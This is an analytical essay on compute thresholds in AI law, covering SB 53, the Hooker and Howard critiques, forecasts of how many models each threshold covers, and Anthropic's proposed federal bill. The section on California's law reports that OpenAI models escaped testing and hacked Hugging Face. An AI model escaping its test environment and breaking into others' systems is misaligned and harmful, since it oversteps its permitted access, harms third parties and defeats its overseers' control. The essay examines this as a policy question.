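Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 models are above a compute threshold and one in five of them is dangerous, while 10,000 are below it and one in a thousand of those is dangerous. A model above the threshold is then 200 times more likely to be dangerous, so compute is an excellent guide to which models to test first. But four dangerous models are above the threshold and ten are below it, so regulators who examined only the models above it would miss more than two thirds of the dangerous ones.

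Whether that matters depends on how dangerous the missed models are. The filter has found the right models if the four it catches could each cause a disaster and the ten it misses could each help with ordinary fraud, but it has mostly failed if a small model can do as much damage as a large one. The early proponents assumed that the worst dangers would appear first in the most capable general-purpose models.

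Other laws also leave a gap. A rule on toxic chemicals may cover drug-discovery software, and a rule on hiring covers a program that sorts job applications, but neither covers a general-purpose model that is just below the compute threshold and good at hacking. Distillation, post-training and better algorithms make such models more common.

### Hooker's critique

Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the language model developer Cohere, made the longest case against thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She concluded that compute thresholds in their current form were "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

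Much of her evidence concerns the loose link between compute and capability, including small models that had outperformed much larger ones. She also argues that governments had adopted precise thresholds without specifying which risks they were meant to address. A threshold for models that could help with biological weapons might need to be quite different from one for models that could help with cyberattacks or disinformation. At the time, no released model was known to exceed 10^26 operations, so the American threshold was aimed at future models and did not address harms that people were already suffering.

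Hooker still saw a role for compute in regulation. She proposed thresholds that would change as the field did, for example by covering a top percentage of each year's models, and an index that would combine compute with other measures of risk. She also asked governments to state which risks a threshold was meant to address.

Heim and Koessler responded that Hooker had raised some relevant challenges but lacked nuance about what thresholds can and should do, and had described the existing regulations inaccurately. They have a good case about the regulations, because the American order and the EU's Act mostly used compute to decide who must notify the government, test models and keep them secure. A rough proxy can be good enough for assigning those duties.

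Their reply is weaker on why the thresholds were set where they were. They wrote that there was "high uncertainty" about the risk from models trained with different amounts of compute, so a threshold might cover too many models or too few. They also thought that the right level depends on how many people want to misuse AI and how well society can cope with an attack, neither of which has much to do with a training run. Hooker was therefore largely right that nobody had justified the numbers.

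Her own proposals have problems too. A rule for the top few per cent of models would cover somebody even in a year when nobody had built anything dangerous. If developers released thousands of tiny models, the same percentage would also cover more of the large ones. An index that includes test results would be more accurate, but nobody can calculate it before the model exists, so it could more easily replace the tests that follow the filter than the filter itself.

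### California's law and the Hugging Face hack

The sponsors of California's SB 53 narrowed the bill to answer opponents, according to a committee analysis for the California Assembly. They excluded foundation models below the compute threshold, dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, and raised the revenue level that makes a company a "large frontier developer" from $100 million to $500 million.

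The California Legislature (2025) adopted its compute threshold knowing that it might miss some dangerous models. It wrote in the law's findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time".

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reported that OpenAI's models had escaped from testing and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. California officials concluded that the hack did not meet the reporting threshold in SB 53, the state's first AI safety law, according to Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. OpenAI, which had once opposed the law, then asked the state to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026).

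"Reporting threshold" could refer to either of two parts of SB 53. The law applies its incident rules to frontier models, which it defines as foundation models trained with more than 10^26 operations, so an incident caused by a model trained with less is outside those rules. The law also requires serious harm or danger before a developer has to report anything. For example, a developer must report a loss of control if it causes death or bodily injury, and breaking into another company's computers usually causes neither.

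Sam McCandlish of Anthropic has blamed the compute threshold. He says a review that California published in November found that relying on 10^26 operations had left incidents such as the one at Hugging Face out of scope. This is plausible, because Kaplan's disclosure about the Claude models shows that a company can build a model that everyone in the industry would call a frontier model but that falls outside SB 53's definition.

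There is also good evidence that the definition of an incident was at fault. Governor Newsom ordered the review in September through the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) and asked for advice on widening the definition of a critical safety incident to include a range of losses of control, "covering recently reported incidents from large frontier developers". The order's list of changes to consider did not include a new compute threshold.

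State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Pho that Newsom should have accepted his earlier bill, SB 1047. That bill would not have covered any smaller models, because its compute threshold was no lower than SB 53's, but it defined incidents more broadly. An incident could include a model acting on its own in ways that no user had requested, if this raised the risk of a critical harm.

The two explanations are compatible. If OpenAI trained the models involved with more than 10^26 operations, the narrow definition of an incident is enough to explain why the law did not apply. If it used fewer, California would have to change both the definition and the threshold to make such a hack reportable. Lowering the threshold alone would achieve little, because a hack that injured nobody could still not have to be reported.

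General-purpose models from one of the largest AI companies caused the hack, and the compute filter was supposed to select exactly such models. Critics in 2023 had in mind harm from a cheap, narrow model or from the careless use of a modest one. Proponents had always accepted that a compute threshold would miss drug-discovery software. If it also missed the models behind the hack, it failed to catch the kind of model they still expected it to catch.

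That would be a serious failure for a law like SB 53, whose main purpose is to gather evidence. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Bateman and colleagues, explains that the law lets companies design their own safety practices but gives the state information to check those practices and write better rules later. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. A threshold that hides the most informative incidents gives those states less to learn from, even if no one is hurt.

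### What the review proposes

California's Government Operations Agency prepared the review with the state's emergency office and four outside experts. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) sets out its main proposals. The review proposes that the state write baseline standards that all AI companies must follow, and that independent organisations test models throughout training, development and deployment. Companies would have to show how they would contain and shut down a model, and the state could order a shutdown in an emergency. The state would also have the power to limit the use of AI to design more powerful AI.

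Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) reports that companies would have to disclose more kinds of incident, and would have 48 hours to report a critical one instead of 15 days. State officials might assign evaluations to auditors so that companies could not choose their own. A staff member at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, told the state senate that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies.

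A broader duty to report incidents would partly answer the objection that harm depends on use, because the duty would depend on what a model had done and its training compute could matter much less. But a report within 48 hours still comes after the incident. A state that wants earlier precautions needs a way to choose developers in advance, unless it imposes the precautions on all of them.

Some of the review's recommendations still depend on size or compute. It recommends that developers with large AI systems prove they can shut a model down. It would also require developers to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development, which is different from training compute. A company could use enormous computing power to run AI systems that do research while training each of its models below 10^26 FLOP, and a threshold for single training runs would not reveal this.

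None of this is law yet. Legislators can introduce new bills from 7 December 2026, and the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to work quickly with them on incident reporting and shutdown powers. They will have to decide what "all AI companies" means. Taken literally, the phrase would cover the developers that fall below the compute threshold, but it would also cover companies that make spam filters.

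## Sparing small developers, and the charge of protecting large ones

Early proponents thought a compute threshold would exempt small companies almost by itself. Compute is expensive, so a developer that crosses a high threshold has usually spent a lot of money and can afford to comply with the law.

Anderljung and colleagues mentioned this only in passing, as one advantage of a threshold at 10^26 FLOP. If the required safety tests, outside audits and better security cost $5 million per model, they would add 5 per cent to the roughly $100 million that a developer pays for compute in a run of that size. At the same price per FLOP, a run of 10^24 FLOP would cost about $1 million, and the same measures would cost five times as much as the training.

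Early proponents of compute thresholds expected any definition of frontier AI to cover too many models, so they suggested a blanket exemption for models below the threshold. They thought small and academic developers would add very little to the overall risk. Much of the benefit to these developers would come from certainty. A doctoral student can multiply a model's parameters by its training tokens by six and see that the law doesn't apply, but would need a lawyer to interpret an exemption for models "unlikely to be dangerous".

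As chips improve, the same number of operations costs less each year, so compute becomes a weaker indicator of a developer's wealth. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) write in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that California's legislators added the $100 million condition to SB 1047 for this reason. If the price of compute halved, a developer could use about 2 × 10^26 operations before the bill applied.

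### What the alternatives would cost a start-up

When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, he asked whether regulators should evaluate a system's actual risks regardless of its cost or compute. *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, published in Transformer the following month, replied that this would hurt start-ups most. Without a compute threshold to decide which models to test, every developer would have to run expensive tests for dangerous capabilities, mostly on models that were predictably harmless, and only the largest companies could afford to do so.

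Like Heim and Koessler that year, Transformer proposed using compute only as a first filter. It suggested a threshold above the compute used for GPT-4 and below the amount people expected for GPT-5. If the new generation proved safe, the threshold could rise again, so only a handful of companies would ever have to comply.

This is a good argument against requiring every developer to test its models for weapons capabilities. It is less persuasive against a screening exam that a start-up could run for a small part of its budget. The proposal also assumed that each generation of models would use more compute than the last, but GPT-5 probably used less than GPT-4.5. A threshold set just below the compute expected for the next generation might have missed GPT-5.

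Ball and Ramakrishnan raise another objection to capability-based definitions. If a law applies only once a developer finds a dangerous capability, the developer has a reason not to look for one, or not to publish what it finds. The temptation would be greatest for a small company, which would have to pay for a test whose main effect might be to bring it under regulation. A compute threshold doesn't create this problem, because a developer can't avoid regulation by staying ignorant of what its model can do.

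### Howard and the case for open models

The opposite worry is that rules written for large developers would end up protecting them. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research and teaching group fast.ai, had given feedback on the white paper. In the month it came out, he attacked it in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023).

Howard argued that a foundation model is a general-purpose tool, like a computer or a pen, so nobody can guarantee that it will never do harm. A regulator who insists on safe models therefore has to keep the model itself from the public and let people use only a restricted service, such as ChatGPT. The company's staff would still have full access and could study the model's parameters, fine-tune it and use it to build its successor. In Howard's view, if AI became powerful enough to justify the regulation, this unequal access would also give a few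 companies more power than society could safely tolerate.

Licensing would add to the problem. A newcomer would need an undemocratic board's permission to build a model as good as the best existing one. Ambitious people would try to get control of the board or rise within the licensed companies. Others would steal a model or spend about $100 million to train their own.

Howard wanted governments to regulate uses instead, by making people liable for the harm they do with AI and requiring them to disclose when they connect it to sensitive infrastructure. For example, he thought governments should secure benchtop DNA printers if the printers could produce dangerous pathogens. He also hoped open models would let many more experts find and counter threats, as open-source software has done in computer security.

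Anderljung and colleagues had acknowledged part of this. They wrote that licensing could centralise power in the licensed companies, that regulators who depend on industry for expertise could come to favour it, and that governments might abuse the power to restrict AI. Their suggested remedies included powers to stop companies from abusing a dominant position, public support for wide access to low-risk systems, and detailed advice from academics and civil society before any rules took effect. But the long paper spends only a few sentences on these risks and remedies. Eight of its twenty-four authors gave affiliations with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft or Cohere, so readers had some reason to want a fuller discussion.

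Howard's objection applies much more strongly to licensing than to compute thresholds. A threshold of 10^26 FLOP that triggered only a reporting duty would have required nothing of start-ups in 2023 and some paperwork from a few rich companies, which would hardly have entrenched those companies. It also would not have covered the open models of the day. The 13-billion-parameter version of LLaMA took less than a thousandth of that compute, so it would have fallen below even the stricter of the white paper's suggested limits for open release, which was a hundredth of the threshold.

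The objection is stronger for a start-up that wants to catch up with the leaders. The start-up would have to cross the threshold, and under a licensing law it would then need permission from officials who had probably taken advice from its competitors. The objection is also stronger for open models large enough to cross the threshold. The white paper says developers should update a model's safeguards when they learn of new dangers, but acknowledges that this may be impossible once copies have spread. A developer that lets anyone download its model could not fully comply, however much money it had.

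Two of Howard's other claims are weaker. He argued that restrictions on training compute were unenforceable because people around the world could train a model together over the internet. If that were true, a licence could not give a few companies exclusive control of the best models, although it might still hold back everyone who obeys the law. He also wrote that developing a model cannot be harmful, because a model does nothing until someone uses it. However, the Hugging Face hack began during OpenAI's own tests. Howard could answer that a test is a kind of use, but rules that apply only to released products would not have covered those tests.

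### How many models a fixed threshold covers

A high threshold protects small developers only while it stays well above the compute they can afford. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) estimated how many models fixed thresholds would cover by the end of 2028. They started from the total compute available for AI, which they expected to be easier to forecast than the number of models.

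An estimate based on historical data had total compute growing 6.3-fold each year, while another forecast put the growth at 3.4-fold. Kumar and Manning gave the lower figure three times as much weight, for a combined rate of about 4.1-fold. They assumed that companies would use 40 per cent of the total to train models for release in 2025 and 2026, and 30 per cent in the two years after that. The rest would go to experiments and running finished models.

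They then divided the training compute among models of different sizes. In recent years the largest training run had typically used between a tenth and half of all the training compute in the database, so they drew the largest run's share at random from a slightly wider range. Models within a factor of ten of the largest had used about 90 per cent of the compute, and those in the next factor of ten about 9 per cent.

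In 2023, for example, the models in their data used 1.35 × 10^26 FLOP altogether. The largest was Google's Gemini Ultra, at 5 × 10^25. Models between a tenth of that size and the full size shared about 1.22 × 10^26. If the average model in that range took 1.5 × 10^25, there would have been about eight of them. Kumar and Manning's program picked models at random until it had used up the compute for each range of sizes. They ran the forecast 1,000 times, which gave these medians and 90 per cent intervals for the cumulative number of models:

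| Threshold | End of 2026 | End of 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 77 (51 to 119) | 165 (103 to 306) |
| 10^26 FLOP | 24 (12 to 38) | 81 (45 to 148) |
| 10^27 FLOP | 2 (0 to 5) | 27 (9 to 56) |

In April 2025 there were about 30 public models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, two of them with more than 10^26. Kumar and Manning's median forecasts imply about 22 new models above 10^25 in 2025 and about 48 in 2028. They warn that this growth could overstretch regulators and burden too many developers unless governments hire more staff, lighten the duties for less risky models or exclude some models altogether.

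They also tested a threshold that moves with the largest training run. Every three months, for example, a regulator could find the largest existing model and cover any new model that used at least a tenth as much compute. In the median forecast, this rule would cover 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028. That steady number would make the regulator's workload easier to plan, and the rule would keep exempting developers who stayed well behind the leaders. But like any rule tied to the frontier, it would depend on figures that competitors do not always publish, and would gradually exempt models that were still dangerous.

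Kumar and Manning checked their method by "predicting" the years 2020 to 2023, and every actual count fell within the 90 per cent interval. This test is fairly weak because they built the forecast using data from the same years. The database also omits many less prominent models, so the true numbers could be higher. But the forecast for 10^26 could be too high if other developers resemble Anthropic, which trained most of its 2026 models with less compute than that.

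More importantly for small developers, the forecast is for the number of models rather than companies. Eighty-one models above 10^26 could come from eight companies with about ten models each, or from forty companies with about two each. The first case would give the regulator more work without covering any start-ups. Kumar and Manning expected more companies to train at the largest scale, and mentioned xAI, Inflection and Mistral as newcomers, but they did not forecast how many developers each threshold would cover, which matters most to the argument about start-ups.

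### Regulating companies by what they spend

A law meant to spare small companies could measure company size directly. Ball and Ramakrishnan proposed this in a paper for the Carnegie Endowment in July 2025. Their sample law covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one. They estimated that only five to ten American firms were building frontier systems, and expected this group to change much more slowly than the models do.

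The idea of regulating AI developers rather than individual models comes from banking and insurance, where American regulators often supervise the company because its products change quickly. Drug regulators can approve individual products because a drug stays much the same after it leaves the factory. An AI system can become riskier after release if its developer changes the software around it or someone finds a new way past its safeguards.

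A rule about companies can also cover risks that do not come from one large model. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of a developer that lets a foreign government steal an important algorithm. Dozens of small models, each cheap to train, might together be as dangerous as one large model. The law would also not have to define a "new" model, because a covered company could report regularly on any important capability it found in its systems.

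Planned spending is known before training, so a test based on it can be applied as early as a compute test. It also avoids some of the disputes about which operations count. For example, if a training run crashes and restarts from a saved copy, a compute rule has to specify whether the repeated work counts, but the company has paid for it either way.

Research spending is harder to define than training compute. The sample law counts spending on research aimed at models whose reasoning is comparable to a typical human's. Companies and regulators could argue for years about which salaries and experiments qualify, whereas the number of operations in a pre-training run leaves much less to interpretation.

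A company might also divide its research among several subsidiaries to keep each one's spending below $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan think courts could deal with this, since banking and labour law already have ways to treat related companies as one. They are more concerned that dangerous capabilities could spread to companies that spend far less. If that happened, they think the largest developers would still need special rules, but they acknowledge that they have no very good answer for the smaller ones.

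A high compute threshold leaves the same gap, since any rule that exempts small developers also exempts those whose models are dangerous. If efficient methods let small developers build dangerous models, lawmakers will have to choose between exempting those developers and regulating their models.

Ball and Ramakrishnan also suggest combining the two tests, for example by covering companies that have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations and spend more than a set amount each year. Such a law would exempt a rich company that trains only small models, and a small company that does one very large training run.

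### The dispute over 10^25 in 2026

In June 2026 Joshua Achiam, who has worked on AI safety at OpenAI, argued against compute thresholds. Shavit, one of the white paper's authors, defended them as protection for smaller models, much as Transformer had in 2024. How much protection they give depends on how high the threshold is set. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework*, also from June 2026, proposed a threshold one-tenth of California's.

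Anthropic would cover only developers that both build models taking more than 10^25 FLOP to train and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. This is close to the combined test that Ball and Ramakrishnan had suggested. The revenue figure would rise with inflation, and a government agency would review the criteria at least once a year. Anthropic thought the compute needed to train a dangerous model might fall, and that a capability threshold might then make sense.

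The revenue condition is more generous to small companies than one Anthropic had considered before. Anthropic's *The need for transparency in frontier AI* mentioned a cut-off of about $100 million in annual revenue, or about $1 billion in research or capital spending, and invited start-ups to suggest their own figures.

In October, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected the next day. He wrote in a post that some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that "it will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (reproduced in 24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). He repeated the objection on 30 November, saying that the proposed threshold was about a hundred times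 below the compute of leading models and that richer companies could absorb the costs more easily than small ones (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*).

An Anthropic spokesperson said the bill represented the June framework's proposals, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). If the bill keeps both of the framework's conditions, Sacks is wrong about most start-ups. For example, a company that trained a model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, earned $50 million and spent $200 million on research would be exempt. His figure for leading models, a hundred times the threshold, also looks too high for Anthropic, since most of its 2026 models used less than ten times the threshold.

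Sacks has a stronger case about the future, and his claim was about what would happen "eventually". The revenue condition would rise with inflation but not with the growth of the AI industry, so a successful start-up could pass $500 million while remaining far smaller than its main competitors. Anthropic's framework would then require it to publish a risk report every six months, hire an independent evaluator and test its own security regularly. If this cost $20 million a year, it would take 4 per cent of revenue for a company earning $500 million, but only 0.04 per cent for one earning $50 billion. The agency could raise the limits at its annual review, but a start-up planning several years ahead could not count on that.

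Safety advocates attacked the same draft as too weak. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that the government could block a model only by going to court and showing an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. Evaluators would not need a licence, so the lawyer Charlie Bullock expected them to compete by offering the least demanding checks at the lowest price. Anthropic promised to rewrite the part of the bill that overrides state laws.

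The draft is therefore very different from the licensing that Howard feared in 2023. A newcomer would not need permission to train or release a model, and the duties would mainly be testing and disclosure. These duties can still burden a growing company, but they give established competitors much less power to keep it out of the market.

*Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks prefers product liability to an approval regime. Howard had also favoured liability, but for the people who use a model harmfully, not those who build it. Liability needs no compute threshold, and it costs a careful start-up little until something goes wrong. But it works poorly for the disasters the early proponents had in mind, because a small company that helped cause billions of dollars of damage would go bankrupt long before paying for it.

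Under Anthropic's proposal, the compute condition may soon matter less than the company's size. If Kumar and Manning's forecast is roughly right, more than a hundred models will have passed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2027, and most developers large enough to meet the financial condition will probably have trained at least one. The law would then distinguish large developers from small ones mainly by their finances, as Ball and Ramakrishnan wanted.
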